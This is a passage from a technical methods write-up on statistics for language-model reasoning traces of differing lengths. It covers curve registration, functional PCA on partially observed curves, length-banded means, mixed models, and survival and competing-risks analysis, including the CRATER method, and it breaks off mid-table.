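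Probe scores are much noisier than those curves, and slopes magnify noise. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 tokens, so its rises and falls add up to 1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each token raises that total to about 56, and the method would mostly be aligning noise. A moving average over 50 tokens lowers the total to about 1.4, but also blurs any event shorter than 50 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true curve, but their proof doesn't cover this case because it allows only for noise that shifts a whole curve up or down.

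Bauer, Scheipl and colleagues (2021), in *Registration for Incomplete Non-Gaussian Functional Data*, used noisy simulated curves to compare a version of the method with their own approach, which models the noise explicitly. When height varied in several ways, the typical error in the estimated warps was 79% lower with their approach. They generated the true warps from the same kind of spline that their approach fits, which probably gave it an advantage.

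The transform also works for whole hidden states, where it becomes $q = f'/\sqrt{\lVert f' \rVert}$ for a vector-valued curve $f$ and all coordinates share one warp. *Spatially Penalised Registration of Multivariate Functional Data* (2022) instead warps the components separately. That may suit sensors that respond at different times, but with hidden states it would combine coordinates from different tokens into a state the model was never in.

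Warping can't change the path length, $L$, of a vector trajectory, so two trajectories are at least $|\sqrt{L_1} - \sqrt{L_2}|$ apart, which is 10 for path lengths of 100 and 400. Longer traces usually have longer paths, so this distance can separate long traces from short ones even after perfect alignment. *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022) explains that software for elastic shape analysis can also remove differences in scale and rotation. Removing scale would equalize path lengths but discard real differences in how far the states move. Removing rotation makes little sense within one model, because each coordinate has the same meaning in every trace.

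A search found no study that applies elastic registration to language-model trajectories.

### Registering traces that hit the cap

The warps of Srivastava and colleagues match the start of every curve to 0 and the end to 1. This is reasonable for a trace that ended naturally, but if the trace hit the length cap, it treats an arbitrary token in the middle of the reasoning as the conclusion. Bauer and colleagues show this problem on simulated curves that stop early, where the standard method stretched one curve so severely around its peak that the aligned curve was implausible.

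Their own data came from 800,000 simulated recordings of an earthquake, each 30 seconds long, and in many of them the ground was still shaking at the end. Their solution lets a curve finish anywhere on the common time axis. Let $g_i$ be the function that converts observed time into common time, and $c_i$ the point where observation stopped. For curves that are complete at the start but not at the end, they maximize the likelihood of the data minus a penalty:

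$$\ell(g_i) - \lambda\, n_i\, \big(g_i(c_i) - c_i\big)^2,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of measurements in the curve. The penalty discourages warps that stretch or compress the whole recording by a large amount.

The choice of $\lambda$ can change the conclusion. Suppose the template rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 8,000 tokens, and one trace has reached 0.7 when it hits the cap at 4,000. A small $\lambda$ places the trace 70% of the way through its reasoning, where its score is ordinary, while a large $\lambda$ places it halfway through, where the same score is unusually high. Bauer and colleagues advise choosing $\lambda$ based on how much the process can speed up or slow down, but few people know this for reasoning traces.

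The method also assumes that all the curves come from one process with a common beginning and end, and that they differ in height in only a few ways. It treats measurements as independent once the template and warp are known, but measurements at neighboring tokens are still dependent. Bauer and colleagues cite proofs that amplitude and phase can be separated uniquely only when the curves differ in height along a single pattern.

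When these assumptions were met, the method performed well. In simulations that cut off each curve at a random point in the last 70% of its course, the results were not much worse than with milder cuts. But even good alignment doesn't remove the bias that attrition causes late in the common axis.

With reasoning data, the analyst also knows which traces ended naturally and which were cut off at the cap. It would make sense to fix the endpoints of the natural ones at the end of the common axis and leave only the capped endpoints free. The axis then represents progress toward a natural ending, so a trace that was looping when it hit the cap has no proper place on it.

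### Shifts and piecewise-linear warps

Simpler warps can go wrong in fewer ways. In *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings*, Williams, Poole and colleagues (2020) compared warps of differing flexibility on recordings of brain activity, which, like model activations, are noisy and high-dimensional. The simplest warp shifts each trial earlier or later. A linear warp also stretches it by a constant factor, and a piecewise-linear warp lets that factor change at a few points, called knots.

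In simulated trials that differed only by a shift, the shift model recovered the true pattern, and the linear model did slightly worse. DTW with barycenter averaging returned a jagged template and needlessly complicated warps.

They then recorded 30 neurons in a mouse over 45 presentations of a smell. The neurons respond to the sniff, whose timing varies. They shifted each trial in time, testing each neuron on shifts estimated from the others. Shifting increased the share of variance explained by a neuron's average response by a mean of 107%. Stretching the trials as well gave no consistent improvement. The estimated shifts closely tracked the start of each sniff, although they had not given the model the sniff times.

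Shifting trajectories in time isn't always enough to align them. When a monkey saw a target and then reached for it after a variable delay, shifts aligned the neural activity around the movement but misaligned the response to the target. A linear warp aligned both. For reasoning traces, a warp made of two straight segments joined at one knot may often have the right amount of flexibility. In the Shakespeare experiment, the reasoning shrank much more after the first candidate answer than before it, so a single linear stretch can't align the traces, and a second segment is needed.

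To guard against overfitting, Williams and colleagues use one warp per trial for all neurons, penalize roughness in the template, and penalize the area between each warping function and the identity line. They also compare every complex model with simpler ones on held-out data.

### Over-alignment and how to prevent it

Suppose every trace contains one 20-token burst of height 1 at a random place in 2,000 tokens. The ordinary average is about 0.01 everywhere, but after flexible warping the average has a single sharp burst of height 1. This shared peak is a real discovery if the bursts all mark the same event and an artifact if one comes from a long formula and another from a change of language, but the plot would look the same in both cases.

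Fitting a separate template to each group makes this worse. Suppose 50 such traces are labeled correct and 50 incorrect, with no real difference between the groups, and each group's template puts the burst at the group's average position. By chance alone, the difference between those averages would have a standard deviation of about 115 tokens. About 86% of the time, the two bursts would not overlap, and the plot would show two large differences between groups that do not really differ. The analyst should instead fit one template to all the traces without using the labels. If one group is much larger, it will dominate the template, and traces from the smaller group will need more warping to fit. Reporting the average amount of warping in each group would show this imbalance.

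Choosing the strength of the warping penalty by fit to held-out traces favors weak penalties, because each held-out trace still needs its own warp, and a more flexible warp will always fit it better. Williams and colleagues solve this by holding out both trials and neurons. They estimate the template from some trials and the warps from some neurons, then measure the fit on the remaining neurons in the remaining trials.

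An analyst could do the same with hidden-state coordinates, but the protection would be weaker because a comma or a line break can change many coordinates at once. A warp that aligns commas may therefore also fit the held-out coordinates. An independent event in the text offers a better test, as the sniff did for the mouse. If warping the probe scores without using the text brings the first candidate answers closer together, the alignment probably reflects real structure in the traces.

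The final result should reflect the uncertainty in the alignment. An analyst who resamples the traces to calculate a confidence interval must estimate a new template and new warps for each resample. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow because it leaves out the error in the alignment. A permutation test, which shuffles the group labels, requires realigning the traces after each shuffle only if the original alignment used those labels. Bayesian registration methods, such as the one in *Bayesian Framework for Simultaneous Registration and Estimation* (2019), estimate a range of plausible warps directly, but they take far more computation.

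Even a perfect alignment can remove a real difference between groups. If correct traces jump from 0.2 to 0.8 at token 400 and incorrect traces make the same jump at token 800, the aligned curves coincide. *Combined Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variations in Functional Data* (2016) criticizes the common practice of analyzing only the aligned curves for this reason. The warps contain the timing difference, so the analyst should compare them too. This is easy when the warps are shifts, because each trace's warp is then a single number, and in this example the groups' shifts differ by 400 tokens.

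Flexible warps need a transformation first. *Functional Modeling of Learning and Memory Dynamics in Cognitive Disorders* (2025) points out that adding two warping functions, or multiplying one by a constant, doesn't generally produce another warping function, so ordinary averages and principal components can give impossible results. Srivastava and colleagues use the square root of the warp's slope, $\sqrt{h'(t)}$. If both axes run from 0 to 1, the square of this function always integrates to 1, so every warp becomes a point on a sphere, and the distance between two warps is the angle

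$$\arccos \int_0^1 \sqrt{h_1'(t)\,h_2'(t)}\; dt.$$

A warp that covers only the first quarter of a trace during the first half of common time is 15 degrees from no warp. *Generative Models for Functional Data using Phase and Amplitude Separation* (2012) calculates principal components of the warps on this sphere and of the aligned curves. An analyst could use the same approach to test whether correct and incorrect traces differ in score height, pacing, or both.

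## Averaging curves that end at different points

After registration, the analyst still needs a way to average curves that stop at different tokens, and functional data analysis is the natural place to look for one. Morris (2014), in *Functional Regression*, credits a 1997 textbook by James Ramsay and Bernard Silverman (second edition 2005) with starting the field. The field's classical methods treat the recorded values as noisy samples of a smooth curve and assume that every curve covers the same interval, which is not true of reasoning traces counted in tokens.

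### A mean and a few patterns

The usual first step is to describe each curve with a short list of numbers. The analyst picks a set of simple functions $B_j(t)$, called a basis, and writes the curve as a weighted sum of them:

$$X_i(t) \approx \sum_j a_{ij} B_j(t).$$

B-splines are a common choice. Each one is a smooth bump covering a short part of the axis. With a bump every 50 tokens, a probe curve of 4,000 tokens becomes about 80 coefficients. Software usually fits the coefficients by least squares with a penalty on roughness, so the curve doesn't follow the noise at every token. As with a smoothing window, the spacing in tokens should be the same for every trace, or longer traces will look smoother.

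The next step is to separate what the curves share from how they differ:

$$X_i(t) = \mu(t) + \sum_k \xi_{ik}\,\varphi_k(t) + \varepsilon_i(t).$$

Here $\mu(t)$ is the mean curve and $\varepsilon_i(t)$ is noise. The functions $\varphi_k(t)$ are functional principal components, the patterns in how curves differ from the mean, ordered from most variation to least. The weight $\xi_{ik}$ measures how much of pattern $k$ is in trace $i$.

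In the running example, the curves differ only in height before any trace ends. Easy traces are 0.2 below the mean and hard ones 0.2 above it at every token, so a single flat component describes all the variation. If some scores also rose late while others fell, a second component would describe that late change. *Penalized spline models for functional principal component analysis* (Yao and Lee, 2006) uses penalized splines, which make it straightforward to let the mean depend on covariates such as problem difficulty.

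### Estimating a curve from part of it

The analyst can find $\xi_{ik}$ by multiplying $X_i(t) - \mu(t)$ by $\varphi_k(t)$ and integrating over the whole axis, but only if the curve is complete. Yao, Müller and Wang (2005), in *Functional Data Analysis for Sparse Longitudinal Data*, solved this problem for studies with only a few measurements per person. R Views' *Exploratory Functional PCA with Sparse Data* (2021) applies their method to wage histories in which each person has at most 13 measurements and some have only 4.

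Their method doesn't smooth each curve separately. It pools everyone's data to estimate the mean and covariance, then calculates the expected weight given whatever was observed:

$$\hat\xi_{ik} = \lambda_k\, \varphi_{ik}^{\top}\, \Sigma_i^{-1}\,(Y_i - \mu_i).$$

$Y_i$ is the list of observed values, $\mu_i$ and $\varphi_{ik}$ are the mean and the component at the same points, $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the weights, and $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix of the observed values, including noise.

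The formula pulls the estimate toward the average curve when there is little data. Suppose traces differ only in level, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each token adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. If a trace's observed scores average 0.2 above the average curve, its estimated level is 0.02 above the curve after one token, 0.10 after 9 and 0.18 after 81. Noise in neighboring tokens is usually correlated, so the estimate from 81 consecutive tokens should be pulled further toward the average curve than in this example.

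A more serious problem is that Yao and colleagues assume the measurements fall at random places, but a trace has one at every token up to its end and none afterward.

### How early endings distort the covariance and the mean

Kraus (2015) and others adapted the standard mean and covariance estimators to partly observed curves. They estimate the mean at $t$ from every curve observed at $t$, and the covariance between $s$ and $t$ from every curve observed at both points. For traces, this mean is the still-running mean, and the covariance between tokens 500 and 1,500 uses only traces that reach token 1,500.

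In the running example, every trace that reaches token 1,500 has the same score there as at token 500, so the correlation should be 1. At token 500 in condition A, half the traces are easy and half are hard, and the variance is 0.04. The 50 traces that continue past token 1,000 are 10 easy and 40 hard. Their variance is 0.0256, and so is their covariance with their own earlier scores. The estimated correlation is

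$$\frac{0.0256}{\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.0256}} = 0.8.$$

It is 1 in B, where the mix stays even. An analyst would conclude that early scores predict late ones less well in A than in B, and would need a second component to describe curves that differ only in height.

In some datasets, no curve covers two distant points. For example, if a researcher kept only a random 1,000-token window from each trace to save disk space, no window would contain both token 500 and token 5,000. *Regularized covariance estimation from partially observed interferometric data* (2026) points out that leading methods for such fragments extrapolate into the unobserved region. Saving every tenth token of the whole trace avoids this problem.

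Most of this literature assumes that curves are missing completely at random, meaning that where a curve stops is unrelated to its values. *Covariate-informed reconstruction of partially observed functional data via factor models* (2023) makes this assumption and notes that Kraus did too. The assumption is wrong for reasoning traces if the score is related to difficulty, because harder questions tend to produce longer traces.

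A weaker assumption is that if two traces have the same scores so far and only one continues, the other would have had the same later scores. Under this assumption, a model that fits the mean and covariance together by maximum likelihood can correct the mean. In A, it could estimate the persistence of levels from the longer traces, extend the finished traces at 0.2 or 0.6, and give an average of 0.40 at token 1,500. The method of Yao and colleagues wouldn't make this correction, because it first estimates the mean from the pooled data, which gives 0.52.

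The corrected average of 0.40 is meaningful if the short traces stopped because some runs had a lower token cap. If they ended naturally, it is the average of an "immortal cohort", because it includes scores for tokens the model never wrote. When all runs share one cap, the correction can't recover what the cap removed, because every trace that stops before the cap ended naturally and no trace continues past it. If endings depend on unseen scores even after accounting for the observed ones, the analyst needs a joint model of scores and endings.

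### Averaging changes instead of levels

Liebl and Rameseder (2017), in *Partially Observed Functional Data*, found a simple way to handle a common case in which a curve's end point is related to its height. They studied weekly auctions in which German grid operators buy reserve power. Each price curve starts at zero capacity and stops at the amount the regulator ordered that week. Bidders ask for higher prices when the order is large, so the curves that extend furthest are also the highest. The ordinary average of 337 of these curves falls in places, even though no individual curve does.

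Their solution is to average the slopes of the curves that are still observed, then add up those slopes from a point $d$ that every curve reaches:

$$\hat\mu(t) = \hat\mu(d) + \int_d^t \big(\text{average slope at } z\big)\, dz.$$

If two curves differ only by a constant, they have the same slope, so losing one doesn't change the average slope. In simulations with 50 to 500 curves, the squared bias of the ordinary mean was about 3 or between 6 and 7, depending on how the endings arose. Collecting more curves didn't reduce it. The bias of the new estimator was essentially zero.

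For traces, the analyst can average the change in score from each token to the next over all traces that contain both tokens. This keeps the within-trace part of the earlier formula for the still-running mean and drops the part caused by traces ending. In the running example, it gives 0.40 after token 200 in both conditions.

The method gives biased results if traces of different lengths also have different slopes. Suppose hard traces rise by 0.1 per thousand tokens after token 1,000 and easy ones stay flat. Four-fifths of the remaining traces in A are hard, compared with half in B. At token 2,000 the summed changes give 0.48 in A and 0.45 in B, a false difference of 0.03. The means of the still-running traces would be 0.60 and 0.45, a difference of 0.15, so summing the changes is still a large improvement.

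Liebl and Rameseder also propose a check. They summarize each curve's level and shape over the interval that all curves cover, then test which of those summaries predict where the curve ends. If only the level predicts it, their estimator is appropriate. With at least 150 simulated curves, the check was correct about 95% of the time or more. But it can't detect a difference that begins after that interval, such as the rise after token 1,000 in this example.

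### One curve per length band

Another approach is to stop looking for a single mean. The mean surface

$$\mu(t, T) = \mathbb{E}\big[X_i(t) \mid T_i = T\big], \qquad t \le T,$$

is the average score at token $t$ among traces whose final length is $T$. The easiest way to draw it is to sort traces into bands by final length and plot one average curve per band. In the running example there are only two lengths:

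| Condition | Final length | Easy and hard traces | Mean, tokens 1 to 200 | Mean afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 40 and 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| A | 2,000 | 10 and 40 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| B | 1,000 | 10 and 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 2,000 | 40 and 40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

None of these curves rises. The still-running mean is a mixture of them, weighted by the number $n_T$ of traces of each length:

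$$m(t) = \frac{\sum_{T \ge t} n_T\, \mu(t, T)}{\sum_{T \ge t} n_T}.$$

At token 500 in A, the mean curve is at 0.40, the average of 0.28 for the short traces and 0.52 for the long ones. After token 1,000 only the long traces are left, so the mean jumps to 0.52.

The surface also helps in choosing a clock. If a drop comes at the same token in every band, counting from the start is appropriate. If it comes at the same distance from the end, counting backward is better, and if it comes at the same fraction of the trace's length, rescaling is reasonable.

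Length bands are less useful for comparing conditions, because final length is an outcome that the condition can affect. The 2,000-token traces score 0.52 in A and 0.40 in B, even though the condition does not change any trace's score. The scores differ because length is more closely related to difficulty in A. Traces that hit the cap need their own band, labeled as longer than the cap.

Covariances can also be specific to length. *Variable-Domain Functional Principal Component Analysis* (Johns and colleagues, 2019) estimates a separate set of principal components for each final length. Among the 2,000-token traces in A, the variance is 0.0256 at both token 500 and token 1,500, and the correlation between the two positions is correctly 1.

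Grouping curves into length bands requires choosing boundaries, which a smooth surface avoids by sharing information between similar lengths. *Variable Domain Multivariate Functional Principal Component Analysis* (Hernández Amaro, Durbán and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach of Johns and colleagues to several measurements per subject and tested it on simulated curves with 10 to 100 points. In one typical setting, the average error in reconstructing a curve was 0.27 with smooth surfaces, 1.40 with five length bins and 1.53 with ten.

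The comparison puts binning at a disadvantage. Every curve was cut to the length of the shortest in its bin, and with five equal bins a curve of 27 points could lose 17. The simulated patterns of variation also stretched in proportion to each curve's length, so they didn't line up even within a bin. Rescaling would have aligned them, but Hernández Amaro and colleagues didn't test it. For a plot of reasoning traces, using bins whose upper length limit is about 25% above the lower one would remove at most a fifth of any trace.

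### Predicting correctness from whole curves

Instead of describing the curves, an analyst may want to know which parts of a trajectory predict a correct answer. *Variable-Domain Functional Regression for Modeling ICU Data* (Gellar, Colantuoni and colleagues, 2014) presents a regression for this kind of problem. Its data, described in R Documentation's *SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) Data*, cover 520 intensive-care patients with acute lung injury. Each patient has one organ-failure score, from 0 to 24, for each day in intensive care, and the table has room for 173 days. Death was one of the outcomes.

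Written for traces, with $p_i$ as the probability that the answer is correct, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} = \alpha + \gamma^{\top} C_i + \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} X_i(t)\,\beta(t, T_i).$$

$C_i$ contains ordinary covariates such as difficulty, and $\beta(t, T)$ is the weight given to the score at token $t$ in a trace of length $T$. If $\beta$ is the same everywhere, only the average score matters. If $\beta$ is zero except in the last 200 tokens, where it equals $T/200$, the sum is the average score over those 200 tokens. If $\beta$ depends only on $t/T$, the model is equivalent to regression on rescaled curves. The analyst can therefore use the data to help choose the time scale, and doesn't need to register the curves before fitting the flexible version of the model.

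The example in Gellar's documentation for *lf.vd* predicts death from the daily scores, age and length of stay. A model of traces should also include length as a separate term, to test whether the probe curve improves on the length baseline discussed earlier. Capped traces need separate treatment, because otherwise the weights at the longest lengths would mostly reflect the rule for labeling unfinished answers. The model uses the final length, which is unknown while a trace is running, so a live monitor would need a different method, such as an ordinary functional regression on the first 500 tokens of traces that reach token 500.

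Estimating a surface of weights takes a lot of data. *Modeling Physical Activity Profiles in COPD Patients* (Hernández‐Amaro, Durbán and colleagues, 2026) smooths the curves first and lets $\beta$ vary at different rates along its two axes. In one simulation with a continuous outcome, the typical prediction error was 0.17 for this method, 0.21 for Gellar's and 0.91 for an ordinary functional regression on curves registered to a common length. With counts as the outcome, the errors were 2.95, 2.96 and 3.02. A single right-or-wrong label carries little information, so the gain for traces may be closer to the small gain seen with counts. The simulated weights depended on curve length in every scenario, which put the ordinary regression at a disadvantage.

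They then applied the method to 110 people with chronic lung disease whose daily step records covered 64 to 1,287 days. The surface had 625 coefficients. They found no conclusive evidence that walking more raised or lowered the rate of hospitalization.

### Question effects and trace effects

Traces from the same question resemble one another, and a functional mixed model includes this by giving each question and each trace its own curve. For trace $i$ of question $q$,

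$$X_{qi}(t) = \mu(t) + c_{qi}\,\delta(t) + B_q(t) + W_{qi}(t) + \varepsilon_{qi}(t).$$

$B_q(t)$ is the part that all traces of question $q$ share, and $W_{qi}(t)$ is how trace $i$ differs from the others. The indicator $c_{qi}$ is 1 for a correct trace and 0 otherwise, so $\delta(t)$ is the difference between correct and incorrect traces at token $t$.

The question effect matters most for uncertainty. Suppose that at some token the question effects have a variance of 0.04 and the trace effects 0.01, and a study has 10 traces for each of 100 questions. The standard error of the overall mean is

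$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{100} + \frac{0.01}{1{,}000}} = 0.020.$$

Treating the 1,000 traces as independent gives a standard error of 0.007, which is almost three times too small. Sampling 100 traces per question instead of 10 leaves the standard error at 0.020, while using 1,000 questions with 10 traces each lowers it to 0.006.

Comparing correct and incorrect traces within the same question is much more precise than comparing them across questions. If each of the 100 questions has five correct and five incorrect traces, the question effects cancel and the standard error of the difference is 0.006. If all the correct traces come from 50 questions and all the incorrect ones from the other 50, the standard error is 0.040, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets also biases the comparison.

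A mixed model doesn't remove that bias automatically. It normally assumes the question effects are unrelated to the covariates, but a hard question may have both a higher probe score and fewer correct traces. The usual estimate of $\delta(t)$ then mixes the within-question difference with the difference between easy and hard questions. To fix this, we can either add each question's share of correct traces as a covariate or subtract the question's average from its traces before comparing them. At late tokens, the average should include only traces still running.

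The R package *refund*, which contains Gellar's model, also has functions for multilevel regression on curves and for standard errors that allow for clustering, according to RDocumentation. Traces that end at different points are still a problem for these models, because a question effect estimated at token 5,000 depends on the traces that got that far.

### Showing the variation

A precisely estimated mean curve can still fail to match any actual trace, as with the jumps that averaged into a ramp. A confidence band doesn't reveal this because it shows uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of the traces. At token 500 in the running example, every trace scores either 0.2 or 0.6, but the band would shrink toward 0.40 as the number of questions grew.

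Plotting individual curves is the simplest remedy. The code in R Views draws 20 small panels with three randomly chosen people in each, which is readable even when the full dataset would have too many overlapping curves to read in one plot. For a summary, the analyst can shade the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile at each token, or plot the mean plus and minus each principal component. Both summaries are best made separately for groups of traces with similar lengths, because the spread changes along with the mean as shorter traces drop out.

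Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, show how much an average can hide. They generated one trace per question from sixteen open models on four benchmarks. Every 16 tokens, they had the model finish the trace 16 times from that point and recorded how often each final answer appeared. The resulting curves track the probabilities of possible answers rather than hidden states, but they raise the same statistical problems.

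Many studies reduce such a curve to entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Entropy doesn't distinguish a model that gives the right answer a 90% probability throughout from one that does the same for a wrong answer. Traces from different models on the same question could have similar entropy curves but differ in which answer was leading and whether it was correct.

Traces with the same outcome also reached it in different ways. In some incorrect traces the right answer never led, while in others it led at first and was then overtaken. Averaging all incorrect traces would blend these two patterns.

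Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues divided the variation in several summaries into parts due to the model, the benchmark, the combination of the two, and individual traces. The shares below come from squaring the standard deviations they report.

| Summary of the trace | Share due to the model | Share due to individual traces |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of answers in contention | 16% | 66% |
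| Changes of leading answer per step | 21% | 60% |
| Movement of the probabilities per step | 32% | 50% |
| Directness of the path | 19% | 67% |
| Point at which one answer stays above 80% | 16% | 64% |

For all of these, traces from one model on one benchmark differ from each other more than the models' averages do, so a plot with one mean curve per model would leave out most of the variation.

Some of that variation probably doesn't come from reasoning. With only one trace per question, differences between traces include differences between questions. Sixteen continuations are also so few that, even if two answers stay equally likely throughout, their estimated probabilities will move by an average of 0.14 from one checkpoint to the next, and the leading answer will change about 64% of the time, counting a tie as its own state. One of the models is also a distilled reasoning model, and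 the 600-token limit may often cut off its traces before it has finished. Sampling several traces per question would separate differences between runs from differences between questions, and drawing a second set of continuations at some checkpoints would show how much of the variation is sampling noise.

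## Modelling when traces end

The mean score among traces that are still running can change just because other traces have ended, so an analyst has to describe when traces end as carefully as the scores. Survival analysis provides the tools for describing when they end.

### Survival function, hazard and number at risk

Let $T$ be the token at which a trace ends naturally. The survival function $S(t) = P(T > t)$ is the share of traces that run past token $t$. The hazard is the chance that a trace ends at token $t$ if it has got that far:

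$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

The number at risk, $n_t$, is the number of traces that have neither ended nor hit a cap before token $t$. If $d_t$ of them end at token $t$, then $d_t/n_t$ estimates the hazard there.

At most token positions, no trace ends, so these single-token estimates jump between zero and large values. A better estimate is the number of traces that end within a window, divided by the total number of tokens that all the traces contain in that window. If 100 traces enter a 500-token window and 10 end halfway through, together they contain 47,500 tokens in the window, and the hazard is about 0.0002 per token.

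To run past token $t$, a trace has to avoid ending at every token up to $t$. The Kaplan–Meier estimator multiplies the estimated chances of doing so:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{k \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{n_k}\right).$$

A capped trace counts in $n_k$ until its cap and then drops out without counting as an ending.

Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, works through eight responses that each share a 512-token window with their prompt. Three finish, and five run out of room at various points because the prompts differ in length. The three completions happen within 256 tokens, when eight, six and four responses are at risk. The estimated share that finish within 256 tokens is therefore

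$$1 - \tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} \approx 0.45.$$

Dropping the five unfinished responses would give 1.00, and treating them as finished would give 0.88.

Nagpal also cut real chatbot replies to fit the same window, so the estimates can be checked against the full lengths. The true share of replies within 256 tokens was 0.491. On the two parts of the dataset, Kaplan–Meier gave 0.480 and 0.466, treating cut replies as finished gave 0.527 and 0.598, and dropping them gave 0.601 and 0.653.

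### When a cap is harmless

Kaplan–Meier assumes that the traces cut off at a given token are typical of those still running there. A single cap fixed in advance for every trace meets this condition because it cuts off all the remaining traces at once. The fractions then cancel, and the estimate is the share of traces still running. The estimator is only needed when caps differ, for example when an analyst combines runs capped at 4,096 tokens with runs capped at 16,384.

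Traces can have different token caps without biasing the estimate if the caps are unrelated to when the traces would have ended. This condition fails if the experimenter gives hard questions higher caps or stops traces that seem stuck in a loop. It can also fail when the prompt and the trace share a context window, because a longer prompt leaves less room for the trace. Suppose 50 easy traces would end at token 1,000 and 50 hard ones at token 3,000. If long prompts cut off 25 of the hard traces at token 500, then 75 traces are at risk at token 1,000 and 50 of them end. Kaplan–Meier then estimates that 33% of traces run past token 2,000, when without the cutoffs 50% would.

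Estimating the curve separately for easy and hard questions gives 0% and 100%, and their average is the correct 50%. This works because the cutoff is independent of the length among questions of the same difficulty. Voinot, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025) call this conditionally independent censoring in *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis*. The remaining error in Nagpal's simulation may come from a violation of the simpler assumption, if longer conversations tend to have longer or shorter final replies.

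No method can recover the survival curve beyond the last cap without assuming its shape. If 22% of traces are still running at the cap, the data determine the median length but not the mean. They also determine the restricted mean, which is the average of $\min(T, L)$ for a chosen limit $L$ up to the cap and equals the area under the survival curve up to $L$. In the running example, the restricted mean up to token 1,500 is 1,250 tokens in A and 1,400 in B. The mean lengths from Jiang and colleagues understate natural length but are correct as restricted means up to the cap.

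Voinot and colleagues prefer differences in restricted means to ratios of hazards. The late hazard is calculated only from traces that are still running, and earlier endings may have left different kinds of traces in the two groups, as they do in the running example.

Every trajectory figure that counts tokens from the start should have a row beneath it giving the number of traces still running in each group. In the running example, the row would show 100, 100 and 50 traces for A at tokens 1, 500 and 1,500, and 100, 100 and 80 for B. Readers would then see that half of A's traces ended just as its mean jumped. A second row should give the number of questions those traces come from, since 50 traces from three questions are weak evidence about questions in general.

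### Right, wrong or unfinished

A survival curve treats all natural endings alike, but a trace can end with a right answer or a wrong one. Statisticians call these competing risks, because a trace that ends one way can no longer end the other way. Suppose 100 traces have the following outcomes:

| | Correct | Wrong | Still running | Accuracy among finished traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At token 2,000 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% |
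| At the cap | 60 | 25 | 15 | 71% |

Accuracy among finished traces falls by 12 points, although the number of correct answers rises from 50 to 60. The extra tokens helped, but the traces that used them were right less often than those that finished early. A plot of accuracy among finished traces would therefore make longer reasoning look harmful.

An analyst who wants a curve for correct endings alone might be tempted to run Kaplan–Meier and treat the wrong endings as censored. If the correct endings come first within each period, half the traces end correctly by token 2,000, the 10 wrong ones drop out, and 10 of the remaining 40 end correctly later. The estimate is

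$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{50}{100}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{10}{40}\right) = 62.5\%,$$

but only 60% of the traces were correct. If the wrong endings come first within each period, the estimate is 73%. The calculation assumes that a trace which stopped at a wrong answer could still go on to finish correctly, with the same chances as the traces still running.

The right quantity is the cumulative incidence, the share of all traces that have ended in a particular way by token $t$. It uses a cause-specific hazard $h_k(t)$ for each kind of ending, which is the rate of that ending among all traces still running. In continuous time,

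$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \big(h_1(u) + h_2(u)\big)\,du\right), \qquad F_k(t) = \int_0^t S(u)\,h_k(u)\,du.$$

With $k = 1$ for correct and $k = 2$ for wrong, $F_1 + F_2 + S = 1$ at every token. In the example, $F_1$ at the cap is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 10/40 = 0.60$.

The incidence of each kind of ending depends on both hazards. If correct endings happen at a constant rate of 2 per thousand tokens and wrong ones at 1, two-thirds of traces eventually end correctly. Halving the rate of wrong endings raises that to 80%, even though the hazard of a correct ending hasn't changed. A difference in how many traces end correctly therefore doesn't show that one group reaches correct answers at a higher rate.

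### CRATER

Jiang and colleagues apply this framework to language models in a method called CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning). They cite Nagpal for applying Kaplan–Meier to generation lengths, and extend the idea by separating correct from wrong endings.

Their data cover 2,787 MATH questions, with ten samples from each of ten model configurations, or 278,700 responses. Overall, 3.4% of responses reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. Dividing the token count by the cap gives a position $s$ between 0 and 1. For a question with features $x$ and a configuration $m$, the hazard of ending type $k$ is

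$$h_k(s \mid x, m) = \exp\big(x^{\top}\beta_k + \log s + \alpha_{km}(s)\big).$$

The features are ten numbers that summarize the question's text, chosen to separate MATH's difficulty levels and subjects. The function $\alpha_{km}$ is piecewise linear, with 18 points where its slope can change and a penalty on each change. A response that finishes contributes the hazard of its ending and the probability of having run that long to the likelihood. A capped response contributes only the probability of running to the cap, so it still adds information without requiring a guess at its answer.

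A one-standard-deviation increase in the main difficulty feature multiplied the rate of correct endings by 0.51 and the rate of wrong endings by 0.93. The models therefore took longer to finish on harder questions mainly because correct endings became rarer.

In all ten configurations, the hazard of a correct ending rose early and then declined. The hazard of a wrong ending varied more across configurations. In the two Qwen2.5 models it peaked later than the hazard of a correct ending, and in the two Qwen3 models it stayed high at long lengths. In these four models and Gemma4 31B, a response that ran long enough became more likely to end wrongly than correctly at the next token.

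Sorting alone can make the hazard decline, even if the model does not become less likely to finish correctly as it works longer on a given question. Suppose half the questions have a constant rate of 4 correct endings per thousand tokens and half have a rate of 1. The overall hazard starts at 2.5 and falls to 1.1 by token 1,000, because the questions that remain are mostly those with the lower rate. The ten features remove some of this sorting, but probably not most of it. CRATER predicted that 7% of single responses would finish correctly by 256 tokens, close to the observed 6%. If questions with the same features had the same chance of success, ten samples would include at least one correct response 41% of the time. The observed figure was 11%, so success was concentrated in far fewer questions than the features could identify.

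The configurations also failed in different ways. The table gives the results for five of them on the 1,387 questions held out for evaluation. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Configuration | Correct | Wrong | Reached the cap | Accuracy among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 78.0% |
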